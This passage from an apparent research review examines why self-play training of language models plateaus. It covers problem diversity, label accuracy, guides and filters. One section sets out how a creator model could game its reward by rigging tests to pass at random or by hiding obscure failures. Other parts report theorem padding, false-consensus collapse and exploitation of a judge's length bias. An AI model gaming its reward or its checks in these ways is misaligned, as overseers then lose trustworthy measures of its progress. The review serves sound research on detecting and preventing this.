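The team came close to testing whether different problems restart progress. At the end of each round, they also trained a copy of the solver on a public set of maths problems with human-written answers. This raised the 4-billion-parameter solver from 48.4% to 51.3% after round two, but only from 49.1% to 49.6% after round three. The 8-billion-parameter solver gained more than the smaller one after round three, rising from 53.6% to 56.8%. These results don't show whether new problems alone would restart a stalled solver, because neither model had begun to decline and the human problems brought better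 labels as well as new content. Testing the 4-billion-parameter solver the same way after its fourth round would have been more informative.

### The diversity illusion

R-Zero's new problems may have been less varied than they looked. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that the 4-billion-parameter solver's average fell from 49.1% in round three to 42.9% in round five, almost back to where it had started. The 8-billion-parameter solver's average fell from 54.7% to 53.1%. They attribute the declines to a "diversity illusion", in which problems look different but exercise the same skills.

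The illusion has two sources. R-Zero's penalty covers only the current batch, so the creator can return to problems from earlier rounds at no cost. The penalty also compares wording, which can differ between problems with the same solution. For example:

- A farm has chickens and rabbits, with 35 heads and 94 legs. How many rabbits are there?
- A car park holds motorcycles and cars, 35 vehicles with 94 wheels in all. How many are cars?

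Both problems reduce to $x + y = 35$ and $2x + 4y = 94$, and the answer to both is 12. A solver that can do one can almost certainly do the other.

Li and colleagues measured repetition across rounds by finding the three earlier problems closest to each new one and asking GPT-4o whether the new problem was equivalent to any of them. For R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. Its solver was mostly practising variants of old problems, so R-Zero's decline is weak evidence against the idea that prompts become less useful with reuse.

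Their method, R-Diverse, changes both the comparison and its range. A 7-billion-parameter coding model translates each problem into a short Python program with generic variable names, and another model turns the program into a numerical vector. The chickens and the cars produce nearly the same program, so their vectors are close. A memory bank keeps the vectors from all earlier rounds, and the creator pays a penalty for getting too close to them:

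$$P = 0.5\,[s_{\max} - 0.5]_+ + 0.5\,[s_{\text{mean}} - 0.25]_+$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the similarity to the closest earlier problem, $s_{\text{mean}}$ is the average similarity to all of them, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A new problem with a closest match of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 would get a penalty of $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.25$. R-Diverse's difficulty reward has a maximum of 0.5, half of R-Zero's, so this penalty would cancel half the reward of an ideally difficult problem.

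R-Diverse also mixes old problems back in, so that 30% of each round's training set comes from earlier rounds.

| Average on seven maths tests, % | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4 billion parameters | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse, 4 billion | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero, 8 billion | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, 8 billion | 55.4 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse improved in all five rounds, so any plateau would come after the experiment ended. The late gains in its average score are less reliable than they look, because more than half of the smaller model's gain between rounds three and five came from two AIME competitions, which have only 30 questions each.

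The memory accounts for most of the benefit. Removing parts of the method lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 52.6% as follows:

- 49.6% without the memory (no penalty for resembling old problems and no replay of them);
- 49.9% without that penalty, but with replay;
- 50.5% without the comparison of skills;
- 51.2% without replay.

The last result, a 1.4-point improvement from adding *old* problems, is hard to explain if stale prompts alone cause the plateau. Li and colleagues attribute it to less forgetting. Labels may also have contributed, since replayed problems keep their labels from earlier rounds, when R-Zero's labeling was more accurate.

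Even with R-Diverse, GPT-4o judged 53% of the last round's problems to be repeats. A solver can evidently keep improving when about half of its new problems are variants of old ones. The experiment supports the idea that variety helped prolong the improvement, but it doesn't establish how much variety is enough.

Difficulty doesn't easily explain the difference. In each round of R-Diverse, the solver from the previous round answered between 47% and 50.5% of the new problems correctly, close to the target. R-Zero's problems were also roughly the right difficulty in the rounds that Huang and colleagues checked. A creator can apparently keep difficulty about right while its problems cover a narrowing range of skills.

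### Guiding the creator with human examples

Human-written examples can also guide the creator. R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), shows the creator zero to five of them before it writes each problem. It draws them from a random 1% or 5% (roughly 2,300 or 11,600) of the about 232,000 web questions in WebInstruct.

| Average on nine tests, % | Before | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | All 232,000 questions |
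|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

The last column shows results for General-Reasoner, a model trained on the full collection without self-play. With 5% of the questions, R-Few roughly matched it at the larger size but scored 3.6 points lower at the smaller one.

Yu, Liang and colleagues say that R-Few delayed the plateau but did not end it. R-Few finished 1.4 to 3.0 points above R-Zero. However, the human questions not only guided the creator; the solver also trained directly on those of medium difficulty, with extra weight and answers from the collection. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better labels. R-Few also selected synthetic problems differently, ranking them by the solver's success rate and keeping the middle of the range. Based on its ablations, the team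 credits both the guided creator and the new selection method.

### Writing problems around recorded mistakes

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagEvo, which uses the solver's failures to guide the creator. After each round, a separate language model, the diagnostician, compares a solution that missed the majority answer with one that matched it. It looks for the earliest step where their reasoning differs, describes the mistake in general terms and adds the description to a memory.

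One problem was to solve $\log_2(x-1) + \log_2(x-5) = 3$. The algebra gives $x = 3 \pm 2\sqrt{3}$, but only the larger value, about 6.46, is valid, because both logarithms need positive arguments. One solution skipped this check. The diagnostician recorded the mistake, and the creator later wrote other problems that required the same check, including one based on $\sqrt{x+6} = x$, where the algebra gives 3 and $-2$ but only 3 works. The solver's average agreement on these problems rose from 48% to 66% and then 75%. DiagEvo stops targeting a mistake when agreement reaches 70%, but targets it again if it comes back.

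Only some of the new problems target known mistakes. The creator writes the rest freely, and the share of targeted problems grows with the number of recorded failures.

DiagEvo also filters out any problem whose most common answer has less than 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. It would remove the chord problem, where the vote was five to four.

The comparison below is the clearest test of guidance among R-Zero's successors, because both versions use this filter and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver, but only one uses the memory to guide the creator.

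| Average on five maths tests, % | Peak | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 69.5 (round 3) | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| DiagEvo | 72.3 (round 5) | 72.0 | 71.4 |

The memory extended improvement by two rounds and raised the peak by 2.8 points. In all three DiagEvo runs, the best score on separate validation questions also came in round five. But scores then declined much as they did in the unguided version, so guidance delayed the plateau without removing it.

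Problems that only targeted mistakes reached 70.1%, little better than free exploration. The benefit came from mixing the two, since free problems keep the training broad and reveal new mistakes for the memory to record.

Label accuracy again complicates the explanation. On 200 shared problems, the majority answers of a solver trained without the memory or the vote-margin rule fell from 83% correct in round one to 65% in round five. Adding the memory raised the round-five figure to 72%, and adding the vote-margin rule raised it to 75%. Better labels may have improved the solver, but they may also be a result of its improvement, since a better solver gives better majority answers.

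DiagEvo uses no human-written problems, but it relies on an outside model. Its default diagnostician is an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, while the solver starts as a base model. A diagnostician with 235 billion parameters raised the maths average by only one more point, so the diagnostician doesn't need to be highly capable. The diagnosis can still be wrong, because its only standard of correctness is the majority answer. If most solutions skip a necessary check, the memory may record the correct step as the mistake.

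### How a creator can earn its reward without teaching anything

These remedies assume that the creator drifts into repetition by accident. In an appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a capable enough creator would have reason to stop giving the solver problems it can learn from. Their system uses reinforcement learning to train one 32-billion-parameter model both as a creator, which puts bugs into real software, and as a solver, which repairs them. The software's tests serve as the verifier.

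Let $s$ be the share of eight repair attempts that succeed. The creator receives $-1$ for an invalid bug, $-0.8$ if $s$ is 0 or 1, and $1 - 1.8s$ otherwise. Harder bugs earn more, provided that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward for a valid bug works out as

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8.$$

The last term is the penalty for cases where all eight attempts fail. The average is $-0.28$ at $p = 0.05$ and $0.09$ at $p = 0.5$. It peaks at about $0.37$ when $p$ is roughly 0.26, though the paper puts this $p$ at "around 0.2". The creator therefore does best by holding the solver at that success rate, whether or not the solver learns anything.

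In what the paper calls the dominant strategy, the creator controls the success rate directly. Suppose it can edit the tests. It writes one that ignores the repair and passes at random 26% of the time. The solver can't improve on this, and the creator gets its best reward for ever. A designer might respond with stricter rules, but each has a way round it:

1. The designer requires tests to give the same result every time. The creator makes the result depend on a scrambled number computed from the solver's code. The same code now always gets the same result, but different repairs still pass about 26% of the time.
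2. The designer requires the original software to pass. The creator adds an exception that recognizes the original code.
3. The designer forbids changes to the tests. The creator hides a random failure in the software itself and makes the code so obscure that the solver can't find it.

In the last case, the solver's best response is to leave the code unchanged. The paper concedes that "dominant" isn't strictly accurate, because the solver could still make things worse, though it has no reason to.

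The tunnel-vision strategy needs much less freedom. The creator chooses one kind of problem whose difficulty it can adjust, and keeps adjusting it. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the creator can add digits as the solver improves. It can also chain problems together. If the solver gets each link right 90% of the time, a chain of 13 has a success rate of about 25%. Once the solver reaches 95% per link, a chain of 26 brings the success rate back to about 26%, but the solver has improved only a little, and at only one skill.

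According to the appendix, this strategy could also affect *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a single model proposes and solves coding tasks without outside data. R-Zero also seems vulnerable, because its reward depends on agreement among the solver's votes and its repetition penalty depends on wording. The chord problem resembles the dominant strategy, since an ambiguous question can split the votes no matter how capable the solver is.

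A reward based only on the success rate can't block either strategy, because changing its formula only changes the rate that the creator aims for. For instance, with a reward of $s^a(1-s)^b$, the best target is close to $a/(a+b)$. Penalties for invalid problems catch crude cheating, such as a test that visibly gives different results on the same code, but not subtler cheating.

R-Diverse's penalty should discourage tunnel vision. Multiplication problems of different lengths translate into almost the same program, and if all the similarities were close to 1, the penalty would reach about 0.6, more than the maximum reward. However, chains of varied problems might escape the penalty, and it does not prevent hidden random failures, which a creator could place in many different programs. A reward for the solver's measured progress on separate, trusted problems would in principle block both strategies,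 but it would be slow to compute and would require problems from outside the game.

Wei, Sun and colleagues recommend basing problems on large and varied collections of real code or documents, and keeping self-play short enough that the creator stays close to its original instructions. R-Few uses human examples for similar reasons. Wei, Sun and colleagues don't propose a new reward term. They also note that a creator may never find the dominant strategy if it doesn't understand the game it is in.

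Their own system showed no sign of either strategy taking over. It improved steadily over 150 training steps and gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software faults. The results were almost as good when the team removed the success rate from the creator's reward and rewarded any valid bug. They suspect that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the creator to learn much from. That noise would also make it hard for the creator to learn to exploit the reward, at least in a run of this length.

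Another of their experiments compares new problems with old ones. One version of the model trained only on repairing valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, with duplicates removed. It did worse than the full system, which kept producing new bugs. This favours new problems, but the full system also learned from creating the bugs, which involves finding tests and understanding how the software works. Training only on creating bugs made the model worse, but it could still help when combined with repairs. To separate the two effects, a second model could supply new bugs throughout training while the policy learned only from repairing them.

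## What keeps self-play running longer: a guide, a proof checker and problem filters

R-Zero stalled even though its problems were new in every round. Its labels got worse while its problems grew more alike, so either could be the cause. Two projects make these causes easier to separate. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) had a creator write theorems for a proof checker, which rules out labelling errors. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) varied the solver's reward and the filter on new problems independently. Both used reinforcement learning, so their results bear on iterative DPO only indirectly.

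### A solver, a creator and a guide

Bailey and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts from 3,323 theorems for the model to prove. Most are school, competition or undergraduate problems that software has translated into the language of the proof checker Lean 4. All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs.

1. For each theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the creator writes one related theorem that should be simpler.
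2. The solver makes eight attempts at every original and new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The guide, a frozen copy of the model, scores each new theorem for its relevance to the unsolved target and for clean form.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The creator trains on a reward that combines difficulty with the guide's score.

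Let $s$ be the share of the eight attempts that succeed. The guide rates relevance $r$ from 0 to 5 and the complexity $c$ of the theorem's conclusion from 0 to 4, and sets $d$ to 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises and to 0 otherwise. The creator's reward, before rescaling within the batch, is

$$R = (1-s) \times \max\big(0,\; r + (2-c) + (1-d)\big).$$

The reward is 0 if no attempt succeeds, if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch, or if $c$ is 3 or 4. A relevant lemma ($r=4$, $c=1$, $d=0$) that the solver proves twice in eight attempts receives a reward of $0.75 \times 6 = 4.5$. An equally hard and relevant theorem receives 0 if its conclusion combines several unrelated claims.

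Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the solver never learns from a wrong answer that won a vote. A false theorem has no valid proof, so its creator gets no reward. Questions also can't have several defensible answers, as R-Zero's could, because a Lean statement has one exact meaning.

But a correct label doesn't make a theorem worth proving. If two premises contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept a proof that teaches the solver no mathematics. The guide is meant to judge whether a theorem is useful, which the proof checker can't do.

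### Passing the baseline's ceiling

The team compared SGS with reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone, using the best of three baseline methods that they had tuned. After about 4 million generations (single outputs from the model), this baseline had solved 1,977 theorems, or 59%. To estimate where each run would end up, the team fitted a curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

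Here $R_C$ is the share of theorems solved at least once after $C$ generations, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches as $C$ grows, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of generations at which the curve has risen halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply it rises.

In fewer than 80 rounds, SGS passed the baseline's estimated ceiling, which is the performance it would reach with unlimited compute, according to the fit. SGS's own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. If all rounds were the same size, 80 rounds would be about 2.5 million generations. The comparison is reasonably fair because attempts at the new theorems count towards the total generations.

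After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts per theorem. This comparison is much less even, because the large model made about 13,300 attempts and did not train on these theorems. The small model needed 6.3 million attempts to overtake it, roughly 470 times as many, and trained on its successes as it went.

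SGS also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline never solved. But it ran for twice as many generations, and the comparison includes only theorems the baseline failed to solve, so a second run of the baseline would probably have solved a few of them too.

A more serious limitation is that all these theorems are in the training set. The plateaus in DPO experiments are on held-out tests, where the policy can stop improving even as it learns to solve more of its training problems. SGS shows that well-chosen new problems can help a model solve training problems it was stuck on, but it doesn't show that they improve its performance on unfamiliar theorems.

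### How the creator degenerates without a guide

Removing the guide lowered the estimated ceiling from 67.1% to 65.5%. This drop is small, given that refitting the curve to random halves of the data changed the estimate by about 1.1 points. But the version with the guide was ahead throughout training, and the difference is clearer in the theorems themselves.

After about 4 million generations, the unguided creator began to write long conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original ones, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long.

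As an invented example, suppose the creator proposes the theorem that for every whole number $n$, either $n^2+n$ is even, or $n$ is prime, or $n^3$ ends in 7. The first alternative is always true, so a short proof exists and the other two are unnecessary. If those two make the solver fail six times out of eight, the creator gets a high difficulty reward for a nearly trivial theorem. This is close to the tunnel-vision strategy that Wei, Sun and colleagues predicted, in which the creator adjusts difficulty without teaching new skills.

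The unguided creator also produced more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver made less progress on the original theorems. Judging the two versions by their number of usable problems would therefore have favored the worse one.

In another version, the team removed the guide and stopped showing the creator an unsolved target. This version did no better than the baseline. The creator's theorems were new and difficult, and Lean checked every proof, but they didn't help the solver prove more of the original theorems. The solver may have learned other mathematics from them, which this experiment didn't measure. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that any supply of new problems at the right difficulty will restart progress.

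The two unguided versions differ only in whether the creator sees a target. Comparing them suggests that aiming at unsolved theorems accounts for well over half of SGS's advantage over the baseline, and that the guide accounts for the rest.

Targets may help partly by keeping the creator's problems varied. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) estimated how many distinct kinds of request appeared among 1,000 generated ones. Without examples, the highest score from any model was 12.0, while prompting with an existing dataset as the seed gave 29.1. This is only indirect support for the explanation, because they didn't train a solver on these requests.

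Bailey and colleagues also tried freezing the creator, which prevents it from learning to exploit its reward. This worked better than the baseline but worse than letting an unguided creator learn, even though the unguided creator eventually degenerated. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen creator wrote, leaving fewer and fewer to train on.

The guide needed more human help than the name "self-guided" suggests. The team ran a long trial, read the creator's problems, noted their flaws and instructed the guide to mark down problems with those flaws. Its rubric penalizes conclusions with many alternatives, so it's unsurprising that these stayed rare. Someone would have to find a different set of flaws for another subject. Bailey and colleagues expect that the guide will have to learn during training for SGS to solve the hardest problems.

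The solver can also cause self-play to stall. Training it with CISPO, which compares attempts at the same problem much as GRPO does, quickly made its responses less varied. It then tended to solve a theorem every time or never, so the creator got no reward for most new theorems. In the end, SGS with CISPO only matched CISPO trained on the original theorems alone. If a policy has lost this much variety, that variety may need to be restored before changing the prompts.

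### Which problems enter training and who checks the answers

Pu and colleagues distinguish two safeguards. **Data gating** controls which problems enter training. **Reward grounding** bases the reward on whether an answer is correct rather than on the model's own rating of it.

In their main task, the creator writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts the output. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model plays both roles. The filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and gives the same output both times. With the filter off, any response in a readable format gets in.

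A grounded solver is rewarded for matching the program's real output. An ungrounded solver's reward is the share of its 16 answers that agree, so it gets the full reward even if all 16 are the same wrong answer. The creator's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the real output or the output the creator gives.

The team repeated the experiment with a small artificial language of 15 operations, in which every valid expression gives exactly one whole number.

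| Filter | Creator's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Before training | Before training | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.002 | 0.38 |
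| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, the filter almost completely made up for the lack of grounded rewards, as the model improved 93% as much with neither role grounded as with both. All four unfiltered runs ended close to zero, whether or not rewards were grounded.

These failures had two causes. Ungrounded solvers converged on wrong answers that agreed with one another. Within about 200 steps, their reward for agreement was near the maximum and their true accuracy was near zero. Grounded solvers failed because the creator filled the training set with programs that have no stable output. For example, a program may print a collection whose order changes from run to run, and a solver can match that output only by luck.

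The results in the small language support this explanation. Expressions in that language can't have unstable outputs, and the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a filter, while the ungrounded ones fell. Each run was tested on only 150 questions, so a score has a standard error of about 0.04. The falls are clear despite that error, but the differences among the filtered runs are not.

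Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their results support this for the rewards they tried, but those rewards were unusually easy to exploit. A creator rewarded with one minus the solver's success rate gets the most for problems the solver always fails. This encourages it to write unpredictable programs in the grounded version and to claim false outputs in the ungrounded version. SGS gives no reward for a theorem that the solver never proves. Testing the filter with that rule would show how much of its importance comes from rewarding problems the solver always fails.

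The filter also grounds training because it runs the programs, so the run labelled ungrounded in both roles still had an outside check on its problems, though not on its answers.

Among the unfiltered runs with an ungrounded solver, Python accuracy collapsed faster when the creator's reward was grounded. Pu and colleagues suggest that clean problems make it easier for the solver to settle on a false consensus. This claim needs more support, because in the small language the run with the grounded creator ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

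### A small leak and an early warning

The team then let a fraction of the rejected programs through, with both roles ungrounded. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new output-prediction problems hardly changed (0.674 to 0.668). That accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak rate, but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several tests stayed near its starting level even at 40%, so that average alone would have hidden the collapse.

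Training can thus go wrong well before ordinary tests show it. Comparing the reward with an independent measure of correctness on a sample of training problems would reveal the problem earlier.

When the team introduced the 5% leak only after 150 clean steps, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 without the leak. Oddly, this is much worse than the result of leaking 5% from the start. Either late leaks are more harmful or results vary a lot from run to run, and the team would need to repeat the runs to tell which.

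A strict filter prevented collapse but not a plateau. In the fully grounded run, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps. It then rose more slowly until step 440, as the solver trained on stored problems, and levelled off. With the strict filter and neither role grounded, fewer than 1% of the creator's proposals were entering training late in the run. The team attributes this shortage to the narrow range of suitable difficulty rather than to the validity check, and suggests adding outside problems from time to time. SGS does something similar by giving its creator unsolved theorems to aim at.

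### Replacing the proof checker with a reward model

In SGS, Lean checks whether each proof is correct, which prevents false theorems from earning any reward and provides the success rate used to measure difficulty. A reward model is a poor substitute in all three respects. It can misrank answers, it gives a score even when a request makes no sense, and its scores have no natural threshold for counting a prompt as solved. An experimenter could treat low-scoring prompts as unsolved targets, but a prompt can also score low because it is unclear.

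The guide should transfer more easily, because it evaluates the problem rather than the solution. A language model can check whether a request is complete, whether it is needlessly complicated and whether it exercises a skill the policy lacks. These checks will be less reliable than running a program twice.

There is little direct evidence. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) notes that earlier self-play work focused almost entirely on verifiable reasoning tasks. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that self-improvement tends to be stronger where the training signal is more reliable. Formal verifiers ranked as the most reliable signal and a model's assessment of itself as the least. The survey found this pattern across very different systems, without a controlled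 comparison.

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the safeguards on open-ended tasks. A creator model reads a Wikipedia article and writes a request that should require searching for information. A frozen copy of the original model writes a marking rubric from the article and grades the responses of a solver model, which sees only the request. The frozen model also rejects requests that are unrelated to the article or don't make clear who or what they are about. The creator and solver train with GRPO for three rounds.

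| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7 |
| Full method, three rounds | 43.1 |
| Creator frozen after round one | 40.5 |
| No filter on requests | 37.4 |
| No penalty for long responses | 32.8 |
| About 9,000 curated prompts instead of self-play | 41.5 |

Without the filter, the creator drifted towards generic requests that ignored the article, and the policy lost all its gains. Filtering therefore seems to help on open-ended tasks too, even when a language model of the same size does the filtering.

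The run without a length penalty performed worst, even though it still had the filter. The solver learned that the judge scored long answers higher and cut its reasoning short to make room for them, until training collapsed. A filter on problems was enough in Pu and colleagues' Python task because answers that agree on a program's one definite output are often correct. It was not enough here because the solver can exploit a judge's bias towards long answers even on good prompts.

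The frozen creator kept writing new requests, but they soon became too easy, and the solver gained only 0.8 points over the last two rounds, compared with 3.4 when the creator kept adapting. This resembles the comparison proposed earlier between new prompts of similar difficulty and harder new prompts, although the policy hadn't reached a plateau and no run reused the old requests.

The same experiment suggests that effort on the judge is better spent on writing rubrics than on grading. Changing the size of the model that graded responses moved the average by at most 0.7 points, but using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered it by 2.8. The smaller model's rubrics often left out specific facts from the article, so almost any response on the topic could pass.

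Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, train the solver with DPO, which makes their method the closest to ordinary preference training. The creator writes a request $q$ and a hint $h$. The solver answers with and without the hint, and the hinted answer becomes the chosen response. No judge compares the two. The creator's reward is highest when the hint makes the solver's unhinted answer $a$ much less likely:

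$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big],$$

where $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) and $a_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the hint halves the probability of every token, $\delta$ is 0.69. Penalties discourage long hints and repeated requests.

A misleading hint can also produce a large $\delta$, so the creator can be rewarded for a bad hint. The team reduces this risk by training the solver only on pairs in the lower half of the range of $\delta$. This filter had little effect in the first round. A Qwen3 model's average rose from 33.95% to 34.96% with the filter and to 34.65% without it.

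After two rounds, that model averaged 35.43%, and the average for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model had risen from 42.77% to 43.90%. Llama's length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 24.12% to 27.86%, with the entire gain coming in the second round, while Qwen3's fell slightly. DPO on self-generated open-ended prompts can evidently work without a judge, but the gains were small, and two rounds are too few to show whether it delays a plateau.

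Yu and colleagues' study of data scarcity is mainly a position paper. It doesn't test whether SGS or problem filters carry over, but it includes a small test of the judges that would replace a proof checker. The test used 150 comparisons designed to mislead a judge through length, formatting or tone. Without a rubric, nine models chose the better response 36% to 54% of the time, which is about as good as guessing or worse. With a rubric, they chose it 64% to 84% of the time. The two dedicated reward models reached only 65%, among the lowest scores. Error rates in ordinary training should be lower because these cases are deliberately difficult, but training tends to steer a policy toward exactly such cases.

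A direct test would run iterative DPO on open-ended prompts with and without the filter. It would also include the comparisons proposed earlier, between old and new prompts and between a reward model's labels and more trustworthy ones. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) provides a starting point for the label comparison. It compares DPO on a model's own judgements with DPO on oracle labels, which the experiment treats as correct.
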